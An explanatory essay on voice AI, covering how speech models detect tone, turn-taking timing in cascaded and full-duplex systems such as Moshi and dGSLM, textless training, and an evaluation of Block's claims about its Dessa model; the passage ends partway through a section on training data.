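A voice system could recognise that a user is sad, choose kind words and then say them too cheerfully. Tests with written or multiple-choice answers can't detect this fault, so researchers have to judge the spoken reply.

*ParaS2S* (2025) pairs each sentence with two contrasting tones. For example, someone might say "I just bumped into my ex" in a surprised or a sad voice. The test scores both what the model says in reply and how it says it. *EchoMind* (2025) separates understanding the speaker, reasoning about their situation and holding a conversation, and uses both human and automated ratings to judge the replies.

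A model can also reply in the wrong tone because it has misunderstood the speaker. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini took a sarcastic remark as praise and replied enthusiastically: "I'm glad you think it's good!" That tone would have suited a sincere compliment, so a better speech synthesiser would not have helped. The paper uses this case to illustrate a type of failure, so it doesn't show how often Gemini makes the mistake.

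### Why models ignore tone

A model can lose information about tone early, while processing the sound, or keep it but fail to use it in the answer. Researchers distinguish these cases by training a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the tone from the model's internal activity at a given stage. If the probe succeeds, the information is still present at that stage, though the model may not be using it.

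When a model that takes in sound fails to respond to tone, the first possible cause is its audio encoder, which turns sound into numbers for the language model. Developers often start from the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Training for transcription teaches an encoder to treat a cheerful "fine" and a pained "fine" as the same word, and does little to preserve the difference in tone.

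Li and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation in two models whose encoders started from Whisper. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a probe at the first layer of the encoder could identify pain in neutral sentences with 74.1% accuracy. At deeper layers, probes became less accurate on these sentences but better at detecting pain that speakers had stated in words. Li and colleagues did not compare these encoders with one trained for another purpose, so transcription training is a plausible but unproven cause.

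Encoders often preserve stronger clues. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) examined four open models using recordings of people speaking matching sentences as questions or statements, or with different acted emotions. In the three models with Whisper-style encoders, probes could still detect from the encoder's output whether a sentence was a question and which emotion was acted. The fourth, Phi-4, had a different type of encoder and lost much of the information about emotion.

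Peng and Nuchged then compared each model's answers from audio with its answers from a plain transcript and from a transcript that stated the tone. In 7 of 11 combinations of model and test, the correct tone was readable late in the model but affected the answer less than stating it in the transcript did. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5-Audio's internal activity separated questions from statements perfectly, but the model answered "statement" for every recording unless the tone was written out.

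The two researchers also edited the models' internal activity. Pushing Qwen2.5-Omni's activity towards "angry" raised the share of angry recordings it recognised from 37% to 100%. This doesn't fix the model, because a strong enough push can also make a model call neutral speech angry. But it shows that the information about tone is in a form that can affect the answer, and that the unedited model gives it too little weight.

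A second possible cause is training that rewards a model for matching a text answer. Chen and colleagues point out that developers usually adapt a text LLM with paired speech and text. Suppose a developer treats the text model's reply to "Thursday is fine" as correct for every recording of that sentence. A reply that responds to the patient's pain then counts as a mistake, and the model learns to ignore the difference between the voices.

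*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* concludes that training objectives are the bottleneck, but its evidence is indirect. The last layers of Ultravox, the model that behaved like a pipeline, still held some information about pitch and loudness. Erasing that information lowered Ultravox's score by only 3.1 points for emotion and 4.0 for sarcasm, while erasing the text information reduced both scores almost to zero. The inference is reasonable, but testing it would require training the same model with a different objective.

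Li and colleagues' last experiment also suggests that models are better at using text than sound. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro two recordings of the same person reading the same sentence and asked which was more likely to involve pain. It scored 52.4% from the recordings alone, 89.4% from written measurements of loudness, pitch and other features, and only 82.2% from both together. A pipeline could include such measurements as notes in the transcript. But the large gains came only from comparing two recordings of one person, and a clinic will rarely have a recording of the caller in less pain.

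The third explanation is that models see too few examples in which tone changes the right reply. *Thinking in Depth, Speaking Directly* (2026) says that existing speech collections lack explanations of how vocal cues should affect a reply. Its team therefore had Gemini 3.5 Flash write these explanations, along with replies, for existing recordings, producing a training set of 380,540 examples.

Yosha and colleagues provide the best evidence that training examples matter. Training Qwen2-Audio on their 4,400 synthetic recordings raised its score on their test from 53.2% to 86.2%. The trained model also scored 87.6% on a second set of 202 recordings by four other speakers, and its speech recognition did not get worse. Training the encoder as well also helped, which suggests that the original encoder was part of the problem. The result covers only stress, and a model has far more to learn about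 the many ways people express feelings.

Models that don't normally respond to tone may already have some of the ability to do so. *ParaBridge* (2026) found that guidance in the prompt made Qwen3-Omni respond to tone much better, then trained the model to do so without the guidance. Its main results come from that single model, and it did not test sarcasm.

### What the tests imply for Block's claim

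Taken literally, Block's claim that the most powerful AIs can't hear how a person feels is false. Most of the models that Luo and colleagues tested could recognise strong anger, and the leading systems in Mangla's study identified most clues about as often as the volunteers did. Further down its page, Block writes that AI is "still nearly deaf to the emotion in our voices". That is closer to the evidence on mild frustration and pain, but it leaves out the other problem, that models often recognise a feeling and still carry on with the routine task.

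These results also weaken the case that a model must work without text to respond to tone. Qwen2-Audio is built on a text LLM, and it learned to interpret stress from a few thousand examples.

The likely causes suggest a better argument for Dessa than the one on Block's page. A model trained only on recorded conversation has no text answer to match, and its training data includes many examples of people responding to tone. A friend who hears "I'm fine" in a shaky voice will often ask what is wrong, so a model learning to predict the next sounds in that conversation can do better by using the shakiness. This could give Dessa an advantage, provided that its encoding of sound preserves the relevant details.

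There appears to be no published test of whether Dessa responds to tone. Block's clips are poor evidence on this point because the user says the words in each clip in only one way. When Dessa gasps at an anniversary surprise, for instance, it may be responding to the news rather than to the speaker's voice.

Mangla's comparison would need some changes, since a model trained without text presumably can't read a transcript. A simpler test would be to play Dessa many pairs of recordings with the same words, such as "Thursday is fine" said calmly and in pain. Listeners who heard only the replies would guess which recording prompted each one. If they were right about half the time, the test would give no evidence that Dessa responds to the patient's tone, however human its replies sounded.

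## How a model listens and speaks at once

Block complains about timing as well as tone. A system could recognise the pain in a patient's voice and still interrupt the patient, or reply so late that the patient asks whether anyone is there. Most of these timing problems come from how a system determines when to speak.

### Waiting for silence

The simplest turn detector waits for a fixed period of silence. A shorter wait makes replies faster but causes more interruptions. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, point out that in OpenAI's earlier systems the language model could start only after the detector had detected the end of the turn. The wait therefore adds to all the other delays.

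A rough budget for one reply from a cascaded pipeline might look like this:

| Step | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| The turn detector waits for silence | 700 |
| The speech recogniser finishes the last words | 150 |
| The language model writes its first few words | 300 |
| The synthesiser produces its first sound | 34 |
| The sound travels to the server and back | 100 |
| Total | 1,284 |

Only the synthesiser's figure is a measurement. In *How we made a text-to-speech model respond in sub-50 ms*, the developer toebee reports that a tuned open synthesiser produced its first sound within 34 milliseconds for 95% of requests. The other figures are assumptions that are fairly generous to pipelines. In *Moshi*, Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) put the typical delay of pipelines at that time at several seconds.

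In this budget, the wait for silence takes up more than half of the delay, and faster models would shorten only the rest. Yet 700 milliseconds is too short for the patient who pauses for a second after "Thursday". Raising the wait to 1,100 milliseconds would let this patient finish, but every caller would wait about 1.7 seconds for every reply.

No fixed wait works well, because people tend to pause longer within a turn than between turns. Figures for real telephone calls in *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling* (Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2022) imply an average pause of about 0.8 seconds within a turn and an average gap of about 0.6 seconds between turns. Pauses and gaps were about equally common, at 7.0 and 7.5 a minute. A detector that relies on silence alone therefore has very little information for telling whether a speaker has finished.

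Developers can give the detector better clues. Nguyen and colleagues mention earlier detectors that combined prosody with simple features of the words, and a 2020 model by Ekstedt and Skantze that predicted turn changes from text alone. The words "I'd like to book a" show that the speaker hasn't finished, however long the pause. A better detector can therefore shorten the wait without changing the rest of the pipeline.

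### How people time their turns

People answer each other much faster than the pipeline in the table does. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages, some from small indigenous communities and some spoken by many millions. In all of them, speakers generally avoided talking over each other and kept the silence between turns short. Answers to yes-or-no questions began an average of 208 milliseconds after the question, according to a review of the study in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469.

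These averages count an answer that starts early as a negative gap, which is one reason they are shorter than the gaps in the telephone calls. The average also depends on the sample. *Human turn-taking development*, another review, mentions a later study of 24 languages that found an average of only 59 milliseconds.

Such short gaps are puzzling because speaking takes preparation. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, estimate that producing speech takes over 600 milliseconds, about three times the typical gap. They infer that listeners predict the end of a turn and prepare their answer in advance. According to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, planning a whole sentence from scratch takes well over a second, and listeners partly switch to planning their reply midway through the other person's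 turn.

A system that starts preparing its reply only after a silence can't work the way a person does. A person would typically be speaking already after 200 milliseconds of silence.

People also talk at the same time. Défossez and colleagues cite an estimate that overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20% of spoken time. Some of it is interruption, but much of it is backchannels and shared laughter, which are hard to fit into a text conversation with strict turns. When Nguyen and colleagues prepared transcripts of telephone calls for a cascaded pipeline, they dropped every turn that fell entirely inside another, so the language model was not trained on any "mhmm" said in the middle of someone else's sentence.

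### Keeping the sound doesn't fix the timing

Poor timing comes from turn detection as well as conversion to text. A turn-based speech-to-speech model such as Advanced Voice Mode avoids the delay of passing text between three models, but it still has to wait for a turn detector.

*PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six voice models on Full-Duplex-Bench, a test that plays recorded users to a model and examines what it says and when. When a user interrupted, Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes in sound directly, took 2.74 seconds to respond, while Moshi, a full-duplex model, took 0.26 seconds. Qwen2.5-Omni gave the best answers of the six, so it was a capable model. Part of its delay may come from its turn detector, which Roy and colleagues borrowed from another system because Qwen2.5-Omni came without one.

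A system can also use text without taking strict turns. Défossez and colleagues describe a 2024 design by Wang and colleagues that runs speech recognition in parallel with a text generator and sends the text to a synthesiser as it is generated. This allows more complex timing than an ordinary pipeline, but the design puts both speakers into a single sequence, which makes heavily overlapping speech difficult to handle.

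### Cutting sound into frames

A full-duplex model works on short, equal slices of sound called frames. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, is the best-documented example. Its frames last 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 per second, so a short word such as "fine" might take up four or five.

A frame begins as 1,920 numbers that record the changing air pressure. Before the language model can predict sound, a component called a codec has to turn these numbers into audio tokens. Moshi's codec, Mimi, describes each frame with eight tokens, each chosen from a list of 2,048 codes. A choice among 2,048 codes takes 11 bits, so a frame takes 88 bits and a second of speech takes 1,100. The uncompressed recording uses 384,000 bits a second, about 350 times as many.

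One of the eight tokens mostly identifies the speech sound, such as the "f" of "fine". The other seven describe how it sounded, including the speaker's voice and the noise in the room. The first of these seven gives a rough description, and each later one describes the error that remains. Another part of Mimi turns the tokens back into sound.

At 1,100 bits a second, there is plenty of room for tone, since speech is thought to convey only 35 to 40. But the developers' priorities also matter. When Défossez and colleagues trained Moshi to predict tokens, they gave the speech-sound token 100 times the weight of each of the others, so a mistake about which sound comes next counted far more than a mistake about its delivery.

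### Predicting the next frame

A full-duplex model predicts frames much as a text language model predicts words, except that it follows two histories, one for each speaker. Call the user's frames x and the model's own frames y. At frame t, the model estimates

p(yₜ | x₁, …, xₜ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The model calculates the probability of each frame it could produce next, given everything the user and the model have said so far. It picks a frame according to these probabilities, plays it, receives another frame from the user and repeats the calculation. *NTPP* (2025) writes the formula with the user's frames only up to t−1, because the user's frame t is still in progress when the model has to produce its own frame t.

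A turn-based model estimates the probability of a reply given the user's whole turn, so it can't start replying until the user has finished. The frame-by-frame formula doesn't require a complete turn.

Silence is one of the model's possible outputs, and it is usually the correct one. The model learns from conversations in which each speaker has a separate track, and at each frame the correct output is whatever the speaker it is imitating did next. Nguyen and colleagues found that each person in the real calls they measured was silent for a little over half of the time. A model trained on such calls learns to predict silence in the same way that it learns to predict the sound after "Thurs".

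### One pause, frame by frame

The patient's pause shows how this works. The times below are invented, but the frames are the same length as Moshi's. Time is measured from the moment the patient finishes saying "Thursday".

| Frames | Time in milliseconds | Patient | Model | Why this is a likely next sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0–400 | Silent | Silent | The pitch did not fall on "Thursday", so more is probably coming. |
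| 6 | 400–480 | Silent | Start of "mhmm" | Listeners often murmur during a pause like this. |
| 7–9 | 480–720 | Silent | Rest of "mhmm" | The model's own last frame was the start of "mhmm". |
| 10–12 | 720–960 | Silent | Silent | The murmur is over and the patient's sentence is not. |
| 13–18 | 960–1,440 | "is fine" | Silent | The patient is speaking. |
| 19–21 | 1,440–1,680 | Silent | Silent | People usually leave a short gap. |
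| 22 onwards | From 1,680 | Silent | "Is Thursday soon enough?" | The sentence is complete and the pitch has fallen. |

The model makes the same calculation at every frame, whether the result is a murmur, a question or silence, so it needs no timer or separate rule for backchannels. Its reply starts 240 milliseconds after the patient says "fine", close to the human average, because it doesn't wait for a long silence to confirm that they have finished.

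The model can mispredict and reply too early. At frame 6, it might give silence a probability of 60%, a murmur 30% and the start of a reply 10%. About one time in ten, it would then start saying "Great, see you then" while the patient was still thinking. When the patient's "is" arrived at frame 13, the model would become more likely to stop, since people who interrupt by mistake often do. If it stopped there, the patient would have heard half the sentence. A turn-based system that doesn't listen while it speaks would have finished it.

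### dGSLM

In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built dGSLM, the first well-known model of this kind. They trained it without text on 2,000 hours of English telephone calls from the Fisher collection, in which pairs of strangers talk for about ten minutes on a given topic. Each speaker is recorded on a separate track.

The model encodes each 20 milliseconds of sound as one of 500 codes. Two identical copies of a language model then process the conversation, one for each speaker, and links between the copies let each use the other speaker's history. Without these links, the two voices left more than twice as much silence between turns as real callers and overlapped for longer.

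Because the frames are short, a long vowel or a silence repeats the same code many times, and a model can do well on such data by predicting that nothing will change. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained dGSLM to predict only the next new code and how long it would last. Listeners rated the versions trained this way highest for naturalness.

To test the model, the team played it the start of a real call and had it continue both sides. Listeners rated the best version 3.70 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 2.38 for a cascaded pipeline and 4.23 for real calls. It laughed 3.6 times a minute, as often as the real callers, while the pipeline never laughed. But much of what it said made little sense. It scored 2.48 for meaning, slightly below the pipeline's 2.70 and far below the 4.21 for real calls.

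Nguyen and colleagues were surprised that the timing was so good, because the codes did not explicitly include intonation. This matters for Block's argument because it shows that removing text from a model doesn't guarantee that the model will preserve tone. dGSLM used no text, but its codes still left out much of the speaker's intonation.

dGSLM was also only a demonstration. It continued recordings and could not hold a live conversation with anyone.

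### Moshi

Moshi made the method work in real time. It processes the user's sound while producing its own, with a minimum delay of 160 milliseconds and about 200 in practice. Half of the minimum is the 80-millisecond frame needed to collect the user's sound. The other half is a one-frame lag that Défossez and colleagues added between the speech-sound token and the seven others because it made the speech more stable.

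Speed was the main obstacle. At 12.5 frames a second and eight tokens per frame, speech takes 100 tokens a second, and a large model that predicted them one by one would fall behind the conversation. Moshi instead runs a large network once per frame to summarise the conversation so far, and a much smaller network uses this summary to fill in the tokens for that frame. Five minutes of talk then takes 3,750 steps of the large network instead of 30,000.

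*Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) describes how Moshi takes in eight audio tokens from the user and produces eight of its own at each step. Moshi also predicts the text of its own words just ahead of the sound, but it does not transcribe the user. Its large network started out as a text language model, so Moshi is full-duplex but still uses text, and any benefit from that text is a matter of training rather than timing.

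Few recordings keep each speaker on a separate track. Défossez and colleagues had 7 million hours of ordinary audio, with all the voices mixed. They used software to separate one speaker from the rest, but the resulting tracks had no overlapping speech, and each was perfectly silent when its speaker wasn't talking. To teach Moshi natural timing, they then trained it on the same Fisher calls used to train dGSLM.

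The user's microphone also picks up the model's voice from the loudspeaker, and a model that is always listening could treat this echo as an interruption. Défossez and colleagues prepared Moshi for this by mixing faint, delayed copies of its voice into the user's track for part of its training.

Moshi also learned to predict the user's side, so it can continue both sides of a recorded call, as dGSLM did. The table shows how many seconds of each minute were silence or overlapping speech in such tests.

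| | Pauses within a turn | Gaps between turns | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real calls in the dGSLM test | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Cascaded pipeline | 0.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| dGSLM without links between speakers | 13.8 | 10.7 | 6.1 |
| dGSLM, best-rated version | 3.6 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Real calls in the Moshi test | 6.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Moshi | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

Moshi came close to real conversation on all three measures. Défossez and colleagues compare it with the dGSLM version that had no links, so the older model's timing looks worse than it was at its best. Moshi's result also depends on how often it is set to pick less likely tokens. Picking them less often improved an automatic measure of its wording but increased the gaps between turns to 12.5 seconds a minute.

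Researchers have kept building on Moshi's design. The Japanese system adapts it to another language, PersonaPlex adds a choice of voices and roles, and *RetroThinker* (2026) uses it as background for work on reasoning in speech models.

### Full-duplex models still interrupt

A model can match the average amount of silence in a call and still speak at the wrong moments. Roy and colleagues tested timing with Full-Duplex-Bench. In some of its recordings, the user pauses mid-turn and the model should let them continue. In others, the user has finished and the model should answer.

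| Model | Took the turn during a pause | Answered a finished turn | Delay before answering, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 98.0% | 94.1% | 0.27 |
| dGSLM | 93.5% | 97.5% | 0.35 |
| PersonaPlex, as first tested | 66.2% | 99.2% | 0.07 |
| PersonaPlex, as released | 43.1% | 90.8% | 0.17 |
| Freeze-Omni | 48.1% | 33.6% | 0.95 |
| Gemini | 31.0% | 65.5% | 1.30 |

Moshi cut in on almost every pause. For the patient who hesitates after "Thursday", it would probably have been worse than a pipeline with a turn detector that waits longer. Gemini interrupted least, but it took 1.3 seconds to answer and failed to answer about a third of the finished turns. Models without a turn detector can therefore still make its two errors, speaking too soon and waiting too long, because a model that starts speaking more readily will tend to interrupt more often.

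A full-duplex model has a better chance of reducing both errors, since it can use the words, the intonation and the whole conversation so far. Training seems to matter a great deal. PersonaPlex starts from Moshi and has the same basic design, yet it interrupted much less. Before releasing it, Roy and colleagues added 1,217 hours of real telephone calls to training data that had been entirely synthetic, and interruptions fell from 66.2% to 43.1%. They also changed the synthetic voices, so the real calls may not explain the whole drop. The released version also replied slightly less often when the speaker had finished a turn.

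These results make Block's description of Dessa as full-duplex less informative than it sounds. A full-duplex model may not have learned when to keep quiet, and the comparison includes neither Dessa nor GPT-Live-1.

### What Block has disclosed about Dessa

Block has not said whether Dessa predicts frames as dGSLM and Moshi do. The description on its page would fit such a model well, and the page plays each clip as two synchronised tracks, one for each speaker. But Block could easily present recordings of any voice system that way.

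Block says Dessa takes in and produces audio, runs faster than real time, and can run on a high-end MacBook Pro. The company says it trained the model on one Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 graphics processors, and used no pretrained models.

"Faster than real time" means that Dessa needs less than a second of computing to handle a second of conversation. If its frames were as long as Moshi's, it would have to process each one in under 80 milliseconds. Any full-duplex model must meet this condition to keep up with the conversation. Computing speed is a poor guide to how soon Dessa replies, because a model can compute quickly and still predict two seconds of silence.

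The claim that Dessa runs on a laptop is plausible. Moshi takes up 16.7 gigabytes uncompressed and 9.2 compressed, so a model of similar size would fit comfortably on one. Running locally also removes the round trip to a server, which took 100 milliseconds in the delay budget above. The claim rules out the very largest models but doesn't otherwise indicate Dessa's size.

Block has not published Dessa's parameter count, architecture or any measured response time. It also hasn't said how Dessa encodes sound, which may matter most for its argument about tone. If Block used no pretrained models, it must have developed the sound encoder itself, whereas Moshi's codec learned to identify speech sounds from an existing speech model. Dessa may not use audio tokens at all. *hertz dev* describes a duplex model that predicts 32 continuous numbers eight times a second instead of choosing from a fixed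 set of codes. Any of these methods could preserve tone well or badly, depending on how the developer trained it.

The rack of processors is also hard to interpret because Block doesn't say how long the training took. A year of training on the same rack uses about fifty times as much computing as a week.

### What the demonstrations show

In the clip about the release, Dessa laughs in the middle of a sentence, at the moment something is funny. Block's caption says other models "wait for you to finish, then laugh on cue", which is a fair criticism of turn-based systems. For a model that predicts frames, laughter is another sound that may come next, and dGSLM already laughed at a human rate in 2022. Dessa may well time its laughs better, but the rate of laughter doesn't measure timing.

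Block adds that Dessa speaks louder when someone asks it to, and that "nobody taught it that". If the model learned from ordinary conversations, people will have asked each other to speak up in some of them. The behaviour is still a good sign, because Dessa has to connect what a request means with a change in its own voice.

In another clip, a person can't remember the title of a film and Dessa supplies it. This takes some knowledge of films and a sense of when help is welcome. But Dessa also has to speak during a pause in the person's turn, which Full-Duplex-Bench counts as a mistake. A model that spoke during 98% of pauses would sometimes produce a clip like this too. To tell whether Dessa has good judgement or a habit of interrupting, one would also need to hear what it does when a person pauses and doesn't want help.

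The conversation with GPT-Live-1 is even harder to interpret as a test of timing. Smooth turn-taking depends on both speakers, so a listener can't tell how much of it comes from Dessa and how much from GPT-Live-1 giving way.

The most revealing demonstration is probably a guessing game that Thurairatnam posted on X, in which a Block intern thinks of everyday objects and Dessa tries to guess them. Caffier reports that Dessa guessed correctly on its first try twice in a row, then kept guessing after being told it had won. The voice sounded very human throughout. Dessa may have learned how a guessing game sounds, with one guess following another, without keeping track of whether the game was over. dGSLM had a more severe form of this weakness, since its conversations sounded natural but often made no sense. However, a single clip can't establish the cause, and text-based models also lose track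 of games.

In another clip, Dessa has a different voice and says it is tired from its job picking produce, then talks about its newborn son. This is a natural answer to "How are you?" for a model that learned by predicting what people say next, since the people in the recordings had jobs and children. Défossez and colleagues dealt with this problem in Moshi by adding a final training stage on synthetic conversations, which gave it one voice and facts about itself. Block presents the variety as a feature and says that Dessa chooses its own voice and personality. But a user who asks this version of Dessa a simple question may get a false answer in a convincing voice.

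Block's choice of clips could hide a high failure rate. Suppose Dessa handled only three conversations in ten well. If the team recorded 40, it would expect about 12 good ones, twice the six on Block's page. All 12 could be live and unsteered, as Block says its clips are. But because Block had every reason to choose good clips, a fault that remains in one is unlikely to be very rare, unless the team kept it because it was funny.

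Even from selected clips, anyone with a separate track for each speaker could time the gaps between turns and compare them with the human average, although nobody seems to have published such figures for Dessa. Measuring the rate of unwanted interruptions requires a larger, unselected sample. Full-Duplex-Bench would provide one, and Block could run its timing tests without revealing anything about Dessa's design, because they need only recorded speech as input and the model's audio as output.

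## Learning to talk without text

By October 2026, several developers had models that take in sound directly and listen while they speak. Block's strongest claim is therefore about how it trained Dessa. The company says that Dessa learned from "Sounds! No text, no pretrained models", so Block gave up almost every shortcut that other developers use to teach language to a speech model.

### Where speech models usually get their language

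Most full-duplex models have a text language model at their core. *F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026) names dGSLM as the exception. A text model has already learned grammar, word meanings and many facts before it processes any sound, so training on speech mainly has to connect sounds to that knowledge.

Starting from an existing text model saves a lot of work. Züfle and colleagues built a full-duplex model from a small Llama text model and about 2,000 hours of synthetic conversation. Training took two days on four graphics processors.

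Text can also enter a speech model later, when the model predicts a stream of words alongside the sound or trains on conversations that a language model wrote.

| Model | Starts from a text model | Predicts text as it speaks | Conversations used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| dGSLM | No | No | Real phone calls |
| Moshi | Yes | Yes | Real and synthetic |
| PersonaPlex, as released | Yes, through Moshi | Yes | Real and synthetic |
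| F-Actor | Yes | In some versions | Synthetic |
| Dessa, according to Block | No | No | Real |

Even a textless model may use components already trained on speech alone, such as an encoder that sorts sounds into codes. Block says it did not use those either. The term "pure speech language model" does not rule out earlier training on text. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) applies it to TWIST, a 2023 model that predicts only speech but started out as a text model.

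### Why sound is harder to learn from

Speech takes many more units than text to express the same words. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, uses the rule of thumb that three words of text take four tokens. The table uses this rule to compare text with several ways of encoding sound, for speech at 150 words a minute.

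| Encoding | Units per second | Units per word | Compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Moshi's frames | 12.5 | 5 | 4 times |
| F-Actor's audio tokens | 50 | 20 | 15 times |
| Apple's frames | 80 | 32 | 24 times |
| Moshi's audio tokens | 100 | 40 | 30 times |

Ramapuram and colleagues assume faster speech, three words a second, which gives them a ratio of 20. A conversation needs even more units because a full-duplex model follows two tracks, one of which is usually silent.

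Long sequences limit how much of a conversation a model can learn from at once. Roy and colleagues trained PersonaPlex on stretches of up to 2,048 frames, which is 164 seconds, or about 410 spoken words. The same number of text tokens would cover about 1,500 words. If a patient mentions an allergy at the start of a call and the system offers a prescription five minutes later, a model trained on such short stretches has had no training example long enough to connect the two.

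Speech also varies in a way that text does not. As Block puts it, "Speech never repeats." The word "Thursday" looks the same in every document, so a text model can combine what it learns from each appearance. Two recordings of "Thursday" differ even when the same person tries to say it identically, and the codes for them may differ too.

Some evidence suggests that the variation does more harm than the length. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (Chou, Zhou and Livescu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wang and colleagues gradually changed a language model's output from text to phones, the individual sounds of speech, and then to audio tokens. Performance dropped most between duplicated phones and audio tokens. Sequences of duplicated phones are already long, because each phone is repeated for as long as its sound lasts. The main change in moving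 to audio tokens is that a sound no longer has one fixed code.

A model trained without text must also learn to pick out words. Speakers don't reliably pause between them, so "Thursday is fine" can be one continuous stretch of sound. The model has to find the recurring pieces, learn how they combine, and connect them with what people are talking about. The audio has no labels showing which differences matter. The model can improve its predictions by learning more about a caller's hoarse voice or the hum on the line, but this doesn't help it learn what an appointment is.

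The content of the recordings is also a problem. People chatting on the phone rarely explain subjects like photosynthesis, and Ramapuram and colleagues point out that speech has no equivalent of Wikipedia, a large, carefully edited collection with many facts in few words.

### Textless models since 2021

Lakhotia and colleagues showed in 2021 that a language model could learn from speech without text. Their model, GSLM, learned to predict the next code in sequences that another model had derived from recordings. dGSLM extended the approach to two speakers a year later. The conversations it generated were well timed but often made no sense.

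One possible remedy was to make textless models bigger. In 2024 Cuervo and Marxer estimated how fast such models improve as developers use more computing to train them. Language models usually improve along a fairly smooth curve, so researchers can train a series of small models and extend the curve to larger ones. According to Ramapuram and colleagues' summary of the result, a textless model might need orders of magnitude more computing to match the language skills of a text LLM, which implies at least a hundred times as much.

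Ramapuram and colleagues think this may be too pessimistic. Cuervo and Marxer used the same training settings for every model size, which tends to understate how well large models can perform.

The codes might also be part of the problem, because they discard some of the sound. Ramapuram and colleagues therefore trained models to generate a continuous picture of the sound's frequencies. Their method, diffusion, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, as many image generators do. With more computing, these models improved in much the same way as the older ones. On certain measures, the best-fitting curves did not reach the level of real speech at any amount of computing.

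The team then trained a model with 16 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, on tens of millions of hours of conversation. It produced emotional, natural-sounding talk among several speakers in several languages, but still struggled greatly to stay coherent for long. Ramapuram and colleagues conclude that making such models larger is impractical with current computing and recordings, unless someone finds a better way to represent or model speech, or adds text.

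They put the language skills of current textless models at the level of a child of three or four, older than the babies in Block's comparison.

Better codes may help. *SpidR* (2025) presents an encoder that learns without transcripts, by filling in hidden parts of recordings and grouping similar sounds. Language models that used its codes did better than those using four earlier encoders on tests of vocabulary, grammar and simple stories. Training the encoder took one day on 16 graphics processors, compared with a week for HuBERT, an older and widely used encoder, which makes experiments much quicker to run. However, the tests only measure whether a model finds a correct word or sentence more likely than an incorrect one, which is far less than a conversation requires.

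Dessa's clips seem much better than one would expect from these results. Block may have found the better representation that Ramapuram and colleagues were hoping for. A live conversation may also be easier for the model than continuing a long recording alone, because the user keeps bringing it back to the subject. Or Block may have left out the conversations in which Dessa lost track of what was happening. In the guessing game, Dessa kept guessing after it had won, which suggests that it does sometimes lose track.

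### What a model gains from text

Most researchers have added text instead. According to *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026), Maimon and colleagues showed in 2025 that a speech model learns faster if its training data alternates between speech and text. In Moshi, the text generated just ahead of the sound can act as a plan for what to say.

Chou and colleagues tested this kind of plan by training two models of the same design, one on speech alone and the other on the same speech with a stream of text running two frames ahead. Each training set had about 10,000 hours of speech. The team gave the models about three seconds of a recording to continue, transcribed the results and used a separate text model to calculate how probable the words were. Improbable words are a rough sign that a continuation makes little sense.

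The text stream made the continuations much more coherent. It barely changed how closely short runs of sounds resembled real speech, which suggests that the speech-only model had already learned what English sounds like but was poor at choosing what to say next. During training, the text stream improved first and the speech followed, as one would expect if the model was using the text to plan the speech.

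Adding text also made the continuations sound less like the original speaker and lowered their scores on an automatic measure of sound quality. But it brought the mix of emotions closer to that of real speech, according to an automatic classifier, contrary to what Block's complaint about text might suggest. This doesn't show that each emotion suited the words, but it gives no support to the idea that text in training makes a voice flat.

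Even the speech-only model in this comparison started from a text model with 270 million parameters. A truly textless model might have done worse, so the experiment probably understates the value of text. The experiment also used small models, and the benefit of text may shrink as speech models get larger. Chou and colleagues found that their model with text came much closer to the coherence of Llama-Mimi, a much larger speech-only model, than their speech-only model did. A developer can therefore make up for missing text with a larger model, though it costs more to train and run.

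### One rack of processors

Block says it trained Dessa on a GB200 NVL72 rack, which links 72 graphics processors and 36 central processors through connections fast enough for them to work almost as one machine. That is far more computing power than a university group usually has, but a tiny fraction of what the leading AI companies have in their data centres.

A rough calculation shows how much speech one rack can handle. Ramapuram and colleagues use a standard approximation for the computing needed to train a model:

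C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of calculations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of units of data. If Dessa has 7 billion parameters and processes 12.5 frames a second, like Moshi, an hour of conversation is 45,000 frames and needs about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ calculations. If the rack sustains 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a cautious assumption for this hardware, it processes an hour of conversation in about 0.04 seconds and a million hours in less than half a day.

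Training would be slower with a less efficient design like Llama-Mimi's, which puts all the audio tokens for a frame into one long sequence. At eight tokens per frame, a million hours of audio would take about three and a half days. These estimates leave out the sound encoder and failed attempts, and in research the failed attempts can easily use more computing than the final model. Still, one rack is enough to train a fairly large speech model on millions of hours within weeks. Block's claim is believable, and it is stronger evidence of the team's efficiency with experiments than of any shortage of computing for the final run.

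For comparison, the first version of PersonaPlex took six hours to train on eight older processors. Roy and colleagues needed so little computation because they started from Moshi, whose developers had already done most of the training.

### "Hundreds of times fewer words"

Block says Dessa learned language from "hundreds of times fewer words" than an LLM needs. Block doesn't name the LLM or give a number of hours, but the phrase allows a rough estimate.

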